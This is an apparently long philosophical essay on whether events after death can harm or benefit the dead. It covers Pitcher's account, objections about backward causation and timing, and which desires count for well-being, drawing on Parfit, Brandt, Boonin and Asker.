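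Pitcher begins with wrongs such as broken deathbed promises, because he expects less resistance there. He thinks the victim of these wrongs is the person who was once alive. He then extends this to harm, saying that a person suffers a misfortune when something goes against one of their more important desires or interests. Living people have important desires about what will happen after they die, so events after their deaths can go against those desires. The subject of the harm is the person who had the desire while alive, so Pitcher can accept the existence requirement.

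Waluchow (1986) points out in *Feinberg's Theory of "Preposthumous" Harm* that Feinberg's 1984 book draws heavily on the paper, which Feinberg read before it was published. The paper let him stop treating interests as victims in their own right. He also dated the start of the harm to the moment when the person acquires the interest that later events will defeat. Waluchow's word "preposthumous" reflects the oddity that the harm comes before the death and the harmful event comes after it.

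Plauché (2005), in *Life, Death, and Harm*, repeats Joan Callahan's observation that, ironically, Pitcher and Feinberg end up agreeing with their opponents that only the living can be harmed. They can accept this. As Scarre (2013) explains in *The Vulnerability of the Dead*, the question whether the dead can be harmed is ambiguous. It can mean whether anything can happen to a person who no longer exists, or whether an event after a person's death can be bad for the person who lived. Pitcher answers no to the first question and yes to the second.

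### The charge of backward causation

If William's death harms Berkeley while Berkeley is alive, but William dies four years after him, the death seems to work backward in time. Walter Ott, in Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead*, compares the idea to reaching back through the decades to punch your great-grandfather on the nose.

Pitcher replies that nothing has to travel back. His argument goes roughly like this:

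1. Some descriptions are true of a person at one time because of what happens at a later time.
2. When a later event makes such a description true, it does not cause any change in the earlier person.
3. "Has a desire that will be frustrated" is a description of this kind.
4. Having an important desire that will be frustrated is a misfortune for the person who has it.
5. So an event after a person's death can make it true that the person suffered a misfortune while alive, without causing anything in the past.

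Pitcher illustrated the first two steps with an example from May 1983, when he was writing and Ronald Reagan was president of the United States. If the world were "blasted to smithereens" during the next presidency, Pitcher says, this would make it true even in 1983 that Reagan was the penultimate president. The blast would affect only which descriptions fit Reagan, not his health, his mood or anything else about his time in office. In Heathwood's example, Mia smokes a cigarette and announces that it is her last. If she smokes another five years later, she makes it the case that the earlier one was not her last, but nobody thinks she has changed the past.

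Pitcher compares the posthumous case with that of a man whose son dies on the other side of the world. He thinks the death is bad for the father at once, before any news arrives, though nobody supposes that some influence instantly crosses the ocean to reach him. Pitcher thinks people look for an influence that runs backward in time in the posthumous case because they misleadingly picture harm as "a kind of alteration in one's metaphysical state".

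This seems to be a good answer to the charge of causation. But it doesn't show that anyone is worse off, because most truths that later events create are neither good nor bad for anybody. Dees (2019), in *Primum Non Nocere Mortuis*, points out that the passing of the year 2019 made it true that Shakespeare had been dead for more than 400 years, and doubts that such a change of status can be a real harm. Being the penultimate president isn't bad for Reagan either. The philosopher James Stacey Taylor similarly objects that even if it is generally unproblematic for later events to make things true of earlier times, Pitcher's side still has to show that it is unproblematic in the case of harm.

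Heathwood answers Taylor by stating the principle the argument needs, which is that a person who has a frustrated desire at some time is harmed at that time in virtue of having it. The later event makes the desire a frustrated one, and under this principle that is enough for harm, without any further influence. That is correct, but the argument then depends entirely on step 4. The sound logic of "penultimate" will not persuade someone who doubts that an undetectable frustration was bad for Berkeley on an ordinary afternoon with a cheerful ten-year-old.

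The example may also make step 4 look easier than it is. William's condition was already present while his father was alive, and it is natural to feel sorry for a parent whose child has a hidden fatal disease. Suppose instead that William was healthy at ten, when his father died, and drowned at fourteen because a rope happened to break. Pitcher's reasoning still implies that Berkeley lived with the misfortune of having a son who was going to drown. This is less compelling, since nothing was wrong yet when Berkeley died. Most events after a death are like this accident. When a woman dies hoping her letters will stay private, usually nothing about her situation already ensures that they will be exposed.

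### Blame, and the date of the harm

Callahan objects that Pitcher's view assigns blame too early. Suppose a negligent mortician buries Zed, who wanted to be cremated. If the harm to Zed took place during his life, the mortician would seem to be blameworthy for it then, well before doing anything wrong. The philosopher Raymond Belliotti replies that the mortician can become blameworthy only when he acts, even if the harm occurred earlier. This is convincing, because blame and harm can also occur at different times when the blame comes first. Someone who sets a bomb to go off in 150 years is to blame today, though no victim will suffer until long afterward.

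Waluchow raises a more awkward problem about when the harm occurs. If somebody burns a living author's manuscript on a Tuesday, we say that she suffered the loss on Tuesday. Yet it was already true when she began the book years earlier that it would burn. If that kind of truth was enough to harm Berkeley in advance, it should be enough to harm the author in advance too. Pitcher and Feinberg could restrict their account to posthumous harm, but Waluchow doubts that they could explain why only posthumous harms come before the events that give rise to them. Pitcher's own examples date the harm differently. The father whose son dies overseas is harmed when the son dies, but Berkeley is harmed while William is still alive.

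They could instead accept the consequence and date every harm of this sort from when the desire began. Then the founder of Feinberg's ruined institution was already in a harmed condition thirty years before its collapse, on the day he first cared about it. Plauché objects that a harm like that has lost its force.

### Whether harm has to change the victim

Several critics think that harm must do something to its victim. For Walter Glannon, it is "a genuine change in the person's intrinsic properties of body and mind" from better to worse. Intrinsic properties, such as having a fever, are those a person has regardless of their relations to anything else. Christopher Belshaw holds that to say someone is harmed is to say that their "internal condition" is worse than it was or would otherwise have been. Taylor says that thwarting people's interests after they die does not affect their lives.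 Hauskeller compares harming to kicking. We can remember or praise someone who no longer exists, but we can't kick them, and he thinks we can't harm them for the same reason.

On this view, posthumous events produce only what philosophers call Cambridge changes, in which something becomes true of one thing because another thing has changed. For example, a woman becomes a widow when her husband dies, even if she is asleep in another country. Scarre observes that even the dead can undergo Cambridge changes. When John Paul II died and the cardinals chose his successor, John Paul I went from being the second most recent pope to the third.

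Pitcher can agree that posthumous events bring about no other kind of change, since he denies that harm requires one. The critics' requirement also rules out much more than posthumous harm. Nagel's betrayed man undergoes no change in body or mind, and neither does the father whose son has died overseas, so on this view neither has been harmed so far. Some critics accept this. But it makes the requirement hard to use as an independent argument against Pitcher, since anyone convinced that these men have been harmed will already reject it. Belshaw says of an author whose book flops after his death that "your experience is the same" either way. Scarre replies that this may just assume that well-being is a matter of experience.

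Scarre tests Pitcher's view with two lives. In legend, King Priam lived to see the Greeks destroy Troy. If he had died while their fleet was still at sea, before anyone in Troy suspected an attack, he would have escaped the grief. But Scarre thinks it counter-intuitive to suppose that everything had therefore gone well for him, when all he had built was about to burn. The second life seems to favour Pitcher's critics. Vin Gough, an invented painter, longs for the approval of good art critics, sells almost nothing, and dies poor and miserable, convinced that he has failed. Years later museums pay millions for his pictures. It sounds strained to say that this fame raised his well-being while he was alive.

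If both reactions are right, later events can harm people but not benefit them, so nobody could do the dead any good. Scarre thinks the reactions differ because the way the stories are told draws attention to different parts of well-being. Priam's story focuses on whether his achievements last, and Vin Gough's on how wretched he felt. When Scarre changes these details, the reactions change too. A Priam who cared only about his own comfort while he lived loses nothing when Troy burns. A confident Vin Gough, who painted for posterity and didn't mind being ignored, does seem to gain when posterity admires him.

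The confident painter also had a happier life, which may account for some of the difference. It is fairer to compare him with an equally confident painter whom posterity forgets. Both felt the same, but the forgotten man was working toward something that would never come. The original Vin Gough's life was still miserable, even with a small addition, and Pitcher's view implies only that it went better than it would have without the fame.

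### An open future

Hauskeller's main objection is that Pitcher can't avoid backward causation. He updates the Reagan example to 2017. If Donald Trump turned out to be the last president, it would be true that Barack Obama had been the second-to-last. But Hauskeller argues that this could not already be true in 2017, because then it would have been impossible for anyone to succeed Trump. Likewise, if it isn't yet true during an author's life that his masterpiece will be destroyed, then nothing bad for him exists while he lives, and the later destruction would have to cause the harm backward in time.

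This argument moves too quickly from what will happen to what must happen. If a coin is going to land heads, then someone who predicts heads is right, but the prediction doesn't prevent tails. Some philosophers deny that claims about an undecided future are true or false in advance. Heathwood argues that Pitcher's view could survive even if they are right, because a desire about the future would then become frustrated only when the later event took place. Heathwood concedes that such a view may have serious problems, but it doesn't require backward causation.

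But Pitcher would have to give up the claim that the harm was real all along, and giving it up would make another of Hauskeller's examples harder to answer. In it, an author's book is destroyed soon after his death, so his life turns out to have been a bad one. Two hundred years later somebody finds a copy that his wife had secretly made, he becomes famous, and his life was good after all. A thousand years after that, everyone has forgotten him, and his life has been wasted again. Aristotle had a similar worry about a dead man whose fortunes rise and fall with those of his descendants. If claims about the future are already true or false, only people's opinion of the author's life changes, because it was always true that he would have readers for some centuries and then lose them. It is harder to deny that the value of his life keeps changing if such claims are not yet true or false.

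Either way, nobody can make a final assessment of a life while any of the person's open-ended hopes remain undecided. Hauskeller finds this very counterintuitive. But people accept something similar about a peace treaty, whose success nobody can judge on the day it is signed.

### Making it true or finding it out

In *Dead and Gone*, Jenkins (2011) argues that events after a person's death have "only epistemological import". They may reveal whether the person succeeded in life, but the person's desires were already satisfied or frustrated before death. Jenkins thinks this explains why later events seem relevant to a life even though they can't harm the dead.

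This is close to Pitcher's claim that the misfortune was there all along, but it does more than leave out the mystery, because finding something out differs from making it so. A doctor who diagnoses William's condition after Berkeley's death reveals a misfortune that Berkeley already had and would have had without the diagnosis. A neighbour who burns the woman's bird catalogue doesn't discover that the woman's wish was frustrated, because it might not have been if the neighbour hadn't burned the catalogue.

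Both can happen in one life, depending on what the person wanted. If Vin Gough wanted to paint well, he had succeeded by the time he put down his brush, and the critics only discovered it later. If he wanted the critics to admire him, his success consisted of their admiration. Jenkins's account fits the first wish well, but it fits the second only if he really wanted something he could complete in his lifetime, such as painting pictures that deserved admiration. Some wishes probably do turn out to be like that, but a wish for one's ashes to go into the sea is hard to read that way.

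### Before death, after it, or at no time

Heathwood sets out a dilemma that brings these disputes together. If an event after death harms a person, it must do so either before the death or after it. It can't do so after, because nobody is left for anything to be bad for, or before, because that would need backward causation. So it can't harm the person.

Pitcher rejects the claim about backward causation, and his reply seems sound. But his position implies that the harm occurs at an odd time. Philosophers who think that frustrated desires are bad for people disagree about when the frustration is bad for them, and the two simplest answers are the time-of-desire view and the time-of-object view.

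On the time-of-desire view, a fulfilled desire benefits a person, and a frustrated one harms them, during the time they have it. Zed wanted cremation for the last twenty years of his life, so if the mortician buries him, he was harmed during those years. The view meets the existence requirement, because nobody can want something without existing. But suppose that on Monday a woman wants fine weather for a wedding on Saturday. On this view, she is already better off on Monday if Saturday is going to be sunny. Steven Luper, who defends a version of Pitcher's position, admits that people typically don't think they have got what they want until it happens.

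On the time-of-object view, a person gains or loses when the thing they wanted happens or fails to happen. This means Zed is harmed on the day of the burial, when he no longer exists. The view also has trouble with living people whose desires are about the past. Heathwood imagines Fabienne, a new fan of the Los Angeles Dodgers, who learns that the team played in the 2018 World Series and hopes they won. They lost, so the view implies that the loss was bad for her in 2018, before she had any interest in baseball.

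Other philosophers have tried to combine the two times. Duncan Purves holds that the benefit or harm occurs at both, and Eden Lin holds that it occurs at whichever comes later. Both proposals still face the difficulty about the dead, because they place the benefit or harm at least partly after the person is gone. Lin therefore adds the existence requirement to his view and accepts that posthumous harm is impossible.

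Another response is to deny that the harm has a date. Nagel thought that some misfortunes are relations between a person and circumstances that may not coincide with him in space or time. This has some appeal for someone like Levenbook, who can't date the harm by a desire. But Heathwood argues that no version of it is satisfactory. Not all harm can be timeless, because a headache is bad for someone while it hurts. It's also implausible that every unfelt harm is timeless, since mocking a living man behind his back seems bad for him when it happens. That leaves the claim that unfelt harms are timeless only when they come after death, which is consistent but looks like an exception made to save the theory.

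Two whole lives differ in total value only if something good or bad in itself has been added to one of them. Under the existence requirement, that addition must have a date, even if the comparison between the lives does not need one.

### A stand-in for the dead person

Some philosophers look for something that outlasts the person and could suffer the harm. Daniel Sperling proposes what he calls the "Human Subject", which always exists, though its existence is "logical or non-material". Belliotti appeals to a person's biographical life, the life a biographer would write about, which can continue after the person dies. In earlier work, Christopher Frugé suggested that people continue after death as abstract objects, more like numbers than bodies.

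Dees defends the idea that a life is an object by comparing a life to Michelangelo's *Pietà*. In 1972 Laszlo Toth attacked the statue with a hammer, breaking an arm and damaging Mary's face. Michelangelo had been dead for over 400 years, but it was clear when the damage occurred and what was damaged. Dees thinks a life is likewise something a person makes, which others can damage after that person dies. On this view, the damage happens at the time of the insult, so it doesn't require backward causation.

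All these proposals have the same fault as Feinberg's earlier view that interests are the victims. If the woman does not become the surviving object, damage to it may not be bad for her. If she does become it, someone has to explain how she turns into an abstraction, and how anything can go well or badly for a thing that feels and wants nothing. Belliotti concedes that, on his own proposal, later events cannot strictly speaking harm a person, though they can lower the value of the person's life.

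### Harm with nobody there

Harriet Baber accepts that harm can occur after death without a subject, and Frugé now prefers this option too in *Value After Death* (2022). He proposes requiring only that a person was alive at some earlier time, not that they are alive when they gain or lose.

Frugé's main argument comes from projects that fail in stages. Aggie, an agricultural entrepreneur, is on holiday on a remote island where no news can arrive, and is having too much fun to think about work. On Friday, backers withdraw the funding for Aggie's water-recycling systems. Over the weekend, the contracts for farm buildings fall through. On Sunday a shark kills Aggie, and on Monday regulators begin to ban the company's crops, which completes the ruin. Frugé finds it arbitrary to say that the failures harmed Aggie from Friday to Sunday and then stopped harming Aggie, and wrong to say that Monday's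 bans did their harm over the weekend. He makes the same argument about benefit with Joan, a physicist who becomes too ill to work. For her sake, her student Albert secretly solves half of her unsolved physics problems before she dies and the other half shortly afterward.

Aggie's case is difficult for anyone who dates a harm during life to the time of the event but dates a posthumous harm earlier. It is less difficult for someone who holds the time-of-desire view consistently, because on that view Friday's losses and Monday's bans alike were bad for Aggie throughout the years Aggie cared about the business. Someone who accepts the existence requirement won't think a line at Sunday is arbitrary, since Aggie ceased to exist then.

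Frugé also has to explain how well-being can remain when nobody has it. He compares well-being to savings. A customer who deposits banknotes never sees those notes again, but the balance stays in the account. In the same way, he suggests, a pleasure ends but the person keeps its value. He also thinks that well-being may be something people create, which can outlast them as music does. A composer might write a rule that turns the next five hundred years of temperatures in various cities into notes, then die just after finishing it. The piece would keep growing for centuries.

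These analogies show that a person's creations can change after the person is gone, which few would deny, but not that well-being is such a creation. A piece of music can get longer without getting longer *for* anyone, but well-being has to be somebody's. The savings comparison has a similar weakness, because when an account holder dies the balance passes to someone else, and nobody inherits a dead woman's well-being. Frugé himself says that his cases are suggestive and not decisive. Of the ways to defend posthumous harm, Pitcher's still seems to require the least, though people must accept that things that haven't happened yet can make them better or worse off today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly finds it implausible to date the harm at the later event and more promising to place it in the victim's lifetime.

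### What an agent can do for a life that is over

Suppose that the woman with the bird catalogue had wanted for years for her village to have a complete record of its birds, that she died in January, and that the agent finishes the record in April. If Pitcher is right, the agent's work changes nothing that she felt, knew or did, but it makes it true that during those years she had a wish that was going to be fulfilled. To use made-up numbers, if the rest of her life has a value of 100 and the fulfilment of this wish adds 2, her life has a value of 102 with the agent's work and 100 without it. The agent can therefore still affect in April how good her life was, though she died in January.

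If her wish was going to be fulfilled all along, that was only because the agent would do the work. If the agent stops in March and nobody else takes over, it was true all along that the catalogue would never be finished. The agent, or the people who run it, would therefore be mistaken to reason that they need not do anything because her wish was always going to be fulfilled. A student makes the same mistake if she skips revision because it is already true or false that she will pass.

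The date of the benefit also affects how urgent the work is. On Frugé's view, the woman gains when the catalogue is finished, so a ten-year delay postpones her gain by ten years. On the time-of-desire view, she gains during the years when she wanted the catalogue, and the delay doesn't reduce her gain, provided that she didn't mind when it was finished and that nothing destroys the work in the meantime. Birdwatchers who want to use the catalogue this spring would still have a reason to ask the agent to be quick.

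## Parfit's stranger and Brandt's birthday wish: which wishes count

Pitcher's account ties posthumous benefit to what people wanted while they were alive. But some of the things people want seem to have nothing to do with how well their own lives go. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease. He feels sorry for the stranger and strongly wants the stranger to be cured. Much later, when he has forgotten the meeting, doctors cure the stranger. On the plain version of the desire-satisfaction theory, this makes Parfit's life go better. Parfit finds that implausible, and it is hard to disagree.

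The forgetting complicates the example a little, because Parfit may no longer want anything for the stranger by the time of the cure. Heathwood quotes a different wording, in which the two never meet again and Parfit never hears about the cure. The benefit to Parfit seems just as doubtful in that version. A hedonist could say this is because the cure never affects Parfit's experience. Anyone who thinks the dead can benefit needs some other reason to exclude the wish about the stranger.

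### What the wish is about

Parfit's remedy is to count only people's desires about their own lives, a view he calls the Success Theory. He illustrates it with a parent in exile who can never hear from his children. If the parent merely wants their lives to go well, and an avalanche kills one of them, that is not bad for him on this theory. But suppose he tried to give them a good start, and his mistakes ruin their lives. The education he chose leaves one child unemployable, another has a breakdown, and a third becomes a petty thief. He has failed to be a successful parent, and his desire to be one was about his own life. Parfit thinks this is bad for him although he never finds out. He thinks it would be equally bad if the children's lives fell apart only after he died, because his death only ensures that he won't find out.

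One of Parfit's strongest desires was that Venice never be destroyed, but the theory also implies that a flood destroying it after his death would not make his life worse. If he had spent fifty years trying to save the city, however, the flood would mean that his life's work was in vain, and his life would have gone less well than people had thought. Parfit called both this last claim and its denial defensible, though he suspected that people who deny it are assuming that only experience matters.

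It isn't always obvious which desires are about one's own life. The exile could say that he wants to live the life of someone whose children do well. Parfit answers that this is not really a desire about the exile's own life, and compares it to a mere Cambridge change, which alters only what is true of someone. This answer may work for the exile, but it is risky for anyone defending posthumous benefit, because the flood that wastes fifty years' work also causes only a Cambridge change in the dead man. If one flood is bad for Parfit and the other isn't, the difference must lie in what he did about Venice while he was alive.

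Mark Overvold, another desire-satisfaction theorist, restricted which desires count in order to exclude posthumous events. Heathwood quotes him as finding it hard to see how anything that happens once people no longer exist could contribute to their self-interest. Overvold proposed counting only desires for things that can happen only while the person exists. By this test, the stranger's recovery does nothing for Parfit, because the stranger can recover whether or not Parfit exists. The agent can also finish the bird catalogue whether or not the woman exists, so finishing it does nothing for her.

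Overvold's limit excludes more than posthumous events, because it depends on whether an event *could* happen without the person, not on whether the person is dead. Strangers in a remote part of the country could mock Feinberg after his death as easily as before it, so his wish for their good opinion doesn't count even while he is alive. The founder's wish that his institution survive doesn't count either, even if it collapses a month before he dies. A desire theorist who only wants to exclude the dead would do better to add the existence requirement explicitly, as Lin does.

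### What the person did about it

Another option is to count people's aims instead of their desires. Heathwood points out that the stranger's cure is not one of Parfit's aims, whereas cremation is one of Zed's, because Zed does something to bring it about by making his wish known. But if telling someone is enough, aims are very easy to acquire. Parfit could give himself a stake in the stranger's cure by mentioning it to a friend, and the woman could give herself a stake in anything by adding it to the agent's orders.

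Kauppinen's account in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* avoids this, because the size of the benefit depends on how much the person did. The paper is about whether living people have reason to care if their past efforts pay off. Its first principle is that it is good in itself for people when their actions contribute to reaching their aims, at least if the aims are worthwhile. Alex and Bert both study hard for an entrance exam and die in accidents before they hear the results. Alex passed and Bert failed, and Kauppinen thinks Alex's life went better in that respect.

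The second principle is that success and failure matter more to a person's well-being when she has put more effort and skill into her aim. Ellie reads a vast literature, raises funds, and digs for two weeks in Peru to find a complete brachiosaurus skeleton. Florence flies to Peru without a plan and spends two weeks in a bar, where a stray dog brings her the same skeleton one bone at a time. Kauppinen thinks success matters more to Ellie's well-being than to Florence's, and that failure would have been worse for Ellie. Buying a concert ticket barely counts as pursuing an aim, so little is lost if the ticket goes unused. Mentioning a wish to a friend would presumably count for about as much as buying the ticket.

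If this account also applies to the dead, it helps with the worry that a catalogue the agent finishes is not the woman's achievement. Her work only has to contribute to the finished catalogue, so it matters how the agent completes it. Suppose she left thirty years of notebooks. If the agent builds on them, her mornings in the fields will have served their purpose. But if it compiles a better catalogue from public records instead, her efforts will have come to nothing, even though the village has its catalogue.

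Kauppinen's condition that the aim be worthwhile resembles a more familiar limit, which excludes desires for stupid or immoral things. Heathwood mentions people who want to spend their lives counting blades of grass or to set fire to a cat for fun. Desire theorists can accept this limit without much effect on the dead, since there is nothing unworthy about wanting cremation or a record of local birds.

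Douglas Portmore argued in 2007 that no plausible limit on which desires count would leave room for posthumous harm or benefit. His first objection was that only desires about one's own life should count, and that nobody had explained which desires those are in a way that includes, for example, a desire for posthumous prestige. This has some force against Parfit, whose examples are clearer than his rule. An account based on effort does better, because a novelist who worked for decades to win lasting readers would have a stake in whether people go on reading her, while Parfit would have none in the stranger's cure. But the account excludes or weakens some of the standard examples. Someone who longs for posthumous fame and does nothing to earn it gains nothing if fame comes by accident, and Zed has very little stake in his cremation because all he did was ask for it.

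Portmore considers the second objection more important: only desires whose fulfilment doesn't depend on the future should count. This restriction would exclude every wish about what happens after one's death. The best reason for accepting it is that people often stop wanting something before it can happen.

### A roller-coaster ride at fifty

In the best-known example, from 1979, Richard Brandt supposes that his six-year-old son has decided to celebrate turning fifty with a roller-coaster ride. Brandt thought that parents planning for the boy's lifetime well-being hardly need to consider this wish, and added that adults ignore their own past desires. If the son has lost interest by fifty, it is hard to believe that missing the ride makes him any worse off.

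Heathwood points out that Brandt's case, though not devised with the dead in mind, casts doubt on every supposed posthumous harm that rests on a frustrated desire. When the time comes to cremate Zed or finish the catalogue, the person who wanted it done no longer wants anything. Anyone defending such harms needs a reason to ignore the boy's wish that isn't equally a reason to ignore the wishes of the dead.

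The simplest response to the boy is that a desire counts only if the person still has it when the time comes. This gives the right answer about the roller coaster, but it also implies that burying Zed does him no harm. Opponents of posthumous harm will welcome that result, but an example in Asker (2024), *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, suggests that the rule also causes problems for the living. Andy loves poetry and wants exactly one poem at his eightieth birthday party. At first he wants Maya Angelou's "Still I Rise", but after careful thought he wants her "On Aging" instead. A few days before the party, a stroke leaves him unable to have desires about anything as complex as poetry.

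Asker thinks the family has a moral reason to read "On Aging", and that if Andy could consider the matter, he would have a reasonable complaint if they read the other poem. If only present desires count, neither of his wishes matters to his well-being, so his well-being gives the family no reason to choose either poem. Someone could reply that reading the right poem respects Andy without benefiting him. Still, the case shows that living people's lapsed wishes also seem to matter. Bruckner's *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* also rejects the rule, arguing that satisfying desires people no longer have affects their well-being.

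### Wishes that expire

A more promising reply starts from the fact that many wishes are conditional. Parfit's example is wanting to swim when the moon rises, but only if one still wants to swim by then. Once such a desire has gone, people can ignore it. Parfit thinks this is common with things we want because we expect to enjoy them, since we wouldn't enjoy them after the desire had gone. A roller-coaster ride is a natural example.

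Wishes about what happens after one's death are different. Parfit did not believe in an afterlife, so his wishes about what would happen after his death could not have been conditional on his still having them then. Zed's wish to be cremated likewise doesn't depend on his still wanting it at the crematorium. So it seems that Zed's wish, unlike the boy's, doesn't expire.

But the boy's wish might have no such condition. Heathwood supposes that the boy was asked at six whether he wanted the ride even if he no longer wanted it at fifty, and that he answered "Yes!" It still seems implausible that staying off the roller coaster is bad for him at all. Parfit gives a more serious example from his own life. From the age of seven to twenty-four, he wanted most to be a poet, even if he later came to prefer something else, as he did. Most people would find it hard to believe that he therefore had a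 strong reason to write poems in middle age, when he had no desire to.

David Boonin accepts a version of this consequence in *Dead Wrong* (2019), where he defends the view that people can wrong the dead by making their lives go worse. He thinks people should be neutral between their own past, present and future desires (Chan 2023, *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*). Asker discusses Boonin's solution through the case of Chris, who for years wanted to hear rock music on his fiftieth birthday. A week before the birthday, his tastes begin to change, and on the day he wants easy listening, which his friends play for him.

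If Chris's old desire was conditional on his still having it, Boonin says it is cancelled, and the friends do not harm him by leaving it unfulfilled. If it was unconditional, they do harm him, but only in the sense that his life as a whole contains one more frustrated desire. They make the rest of his life go better, because he gets the music he now wants. Boonin thinks the harm sounds absurd only because people take it to be about the rest of Chris's life. The dead have no life left to make worse, but someone can still harm them in the whole-life sense.

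Parfit had already shown how demanding this kind of neutrality can be. Suppose he has worked and paid to save Venice for fifty years, and then a new passion makes him stop caring about the city. He has only a few years left. If strength and duration both count, his two strongest desires of the past fifty years, that Venice be saved and that he help to save it, may outweigh everything he will want from now on. A theorist who counts past desires equally may have to say that it would be worse for him to stop paying. Boonin can add that stopping makes the rest of Parfit's life go better, but the conclusion about his life as a whole still stands.

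### Changing one's mind and dying

Asker argues that Boonin has solved only one of two problems. Some people find it implausible that Chris's friends make the rest of his life go worse. Boonin's distinction answers them, because it says the friends harm his life as a whole, not the rest of it. Other people find it implausible that the friends harm Chris *at all*, because he changed his mind. The distinction doesn't answer them, because it still implies that the friends harm him.

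Andy's case shows why the distinction isn't enough. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that fulfilling either of his wishes counts as 10 and frustrating it counts as −10. Reading "On Aging" fulfils the later wish and frustrates the earlier one, for a total of 0. Reading "Still I Rise" does the reverse and also totals 0. So Boonin's approach gives the family no reason, as far as Andy's desires go, to choose the poem he settled on. The stroke has left him with no desires about poetry for the rest of his life, so all these gains and losses belong to his life as a whole, and the distinction doesn't separate them. Asker's third character, Alex, is like Andy except that he wants the poem read at his funeral, and the result is the same.

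Asker therefore prefers to amend the principle behind the desire-based defence of posthumous harm, as Steven Luper also does. On the amended principle, an event harms a person if three conditions hold:

1. The person wants something to be the case.
2. The event prevents it from being the case.
3. The person will not abandon the desire before its time comes.

In Asker's sense, people abandon a desire when they change their minds, whether or not they notice, but not when they have a stroke or die. If abandoned desires don't count, "On Aging" is now worth 10 to Andy and "Still I Rise" is worth minus 10. It also follows that the boy who outgrows roller coasters loses nothing, while Zed is still harmed.

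Boonin rejected this amendment as ad hoc because he saw no reason why abandoning a desire should affect well-being differently from losing it involuntarily. Asker offers an analogy with promises. If someone promises an artist to show their work in a gallery no matter what, and the artist later says not to bother, the promise is void. It would be odd to say that the artist's death released the promisor in the same way. Asker makes a similar point about parents who leave their estate equally to two children no matter what, then quarrel with one of them and write a new will, which is the only one that counts.

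Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist may seem to be a counterexample. The Russian expects to inherit land and makes his wife promise to give it to the poor, even if he later loses his ideals and begs her not to. When he does, it seems she should keep her promise. Asker answers by reversing the story. If he had first made her promise to keep the land and later wanted to give it away, the old promise would seem much weaker. So the reason to keep the original promise is probably that it helps the poor. The analogy doesn't prove anything about well-being, since promises are about what people owe one another, but it makes the distinction look less arbitrary than Boonin thought.

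The distinction seems to work less well for the boy if, as Heathwood supposes, he stops wanting the ride because he hits his head. He hasn't changed his mind, yet it still seems that we can ignore the wish when he is fifty. This appears to conflict with Andy's case, in which the wish still counts after a brain injury. But Andy chose his poem as an adult, after careful thought, shortly before the party. The boy's wish was a small child's fancy, and he has had decades to form it again. If he had looked forward to the ride for forty years and hit his head the week before, it would be less obvious that his wish didn't matter. Asker allows for a further condition, that the desire be long-standing and stable, which would exclude the child's fancy.

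This condition also helps with Portmore's two objections to the amended principle. If Alex keeps switching between the two poems, the one that counts depends on which he wants when he dies, which seems arbitrary. And if someone works for years toward a goal and drops it only because of a sudden infatuation, it seems wrong that the old goal should count for nothing. Asker can exclude both the wavering and the infatuation as too unstable. Asker also stresses that the principle gives only a sufficient condition for harm, so it doesn't imply that frustrating an abandoned desire is harmless.

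That is enough for Asker's conclusion that the amended principle handles both problems and supports the possibility of posthumous harm in standard cases. It is less helpful to someone who has to act for a dead person. If the woman had worked on her catalogue for thirty years and lost interest in birds a month before she died, the principle doesn't determine whether finishing it would benefit her.

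Another difficulty concerns people who never had the chance to change their minds. Suppose Brandt's son dies at seven, having asked his father to take the ride on what would have been the boy's fiftieth birthday. He never abandoned the wish, but he almost certainly would have if he had lived. Asker grants that such results are controversial, but thinks it plausible that only people's actual desires and actual changes of mind affect how well their lives go. On this view, if the boy's wish doesn't count, it must be because he was a small child when he made it, not because he would have outgrown it.

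### Harms that are already in the past

One could also accept that missing the ride harms the boy but deny that anyone needs to care. If the harm belongs to the time when he had the wish, it is in the past by the time he is fifty, and people seem to care less about their past misfortunes than their future ones. Heathwood cites Parfit's example of a patient who learns that he either had a ten-hour painful procedure yesterday or will have a one-hour procedure, just as painful, tomorrow. He will remember neither. It seems reasonable for him to hope that he had the ten hours yesterday, even though that means much more pain.

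This would explain why nobody has to book the roller coaster, but it would also explain why nobody has to cremate Zed, whose harm is in the past too. Heathwood notes that this way of defending posthumous harm may achieve little, because the harm would be real but might no longer matter. However, past harms may still matter somewhat, the patient's preference is less obviously rational for frustrated desires than for pain, and it is debatable whether other people should share it.

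Dorsey (2017) develops the last of these thoughts in *Prudence and past selves*, arguing that a bias toward the present and future is defensible for some goods, but that the success or failure of a long-term project matters equally no matter when the person had it. As Kauppinen reports the argument, someone who starts knitting a sweater counts on her future self to recognise the effort and finish the job. Her present self will also be a past self one day, so it would be "normatively unsavory" of her to expect that cooperation while giving no weight to her earlier self's projects.

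Kauppinen objects that the argument treats a person's past and present selves sometimes as different parties and sometimes as one. If they are different, the present self can ignore the past one without failing in anything it owes itself. If they are one person, no bargain is needed, because her past good is already part of her own good. In *Dale Dorsey, A Theory of Prudence*, a review of Dorsey's later book, Frugé suspects that the argument begs the question, since people who think the bias is rational won't find anything unsavoury in acting on it.

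Even if the argument works, it can't apply directly to the dead. Parfit observed that we cannot ask whether a dead man should try to fulfil his past desires. An agent who tried to fulfil them for him would need a reason to care about *his* good, and what the man owes to his earlier self doesn't provide one. But Dorsey's distinction between projects and other goods is still useful. We can sensibly stop worrying about a toothache the woman had in 1990 and still care whether her thirty years of work came to anything. The distinction also separates her project from the boy's mere idea for a party, without appealing to how each of them lost the wish.

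Kauppinen draws the same line, and thinks that an aim someone pursued can matter even after they have given it up. If a man has stopped trying to publish his poems and a friend gets a publisher to accept them, this is at least somewhat in the man's interest. Frugé reports Dorsey's related claim that it can be better for a person to pursue a project they have long valued than an incompatible one they suddenly prefer. Frugé agrees, but suspects that in such cases the person really values the old project more. This would also explain Portmore's case of infatuation, but it wouldn't apply to someone who has sincerely and calmly stopped caring.

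### What a dead person's wish needs

Several views survive these cases, and they require different things of a wish before its fulfilment could benefit a dead person:

- On Parfit's Success Theory, the wish must be about how the person's own life goes, as a wish for one's life's work to succeed is.
- On Boonin's view, the wish must not have been conditional on its own persistence. It can count even if the person later gave it up.
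- On Asker's amended principle, the wish is safe if the person never abandoned it, and safer if it was also long-standing and stable.
- On an account like Kauppinen's or Dorsey's, the wish must belong to a project that the person took up. For Kauppinen, the project must also be worthwhile, and the person's own efforts must help to bring about the result.

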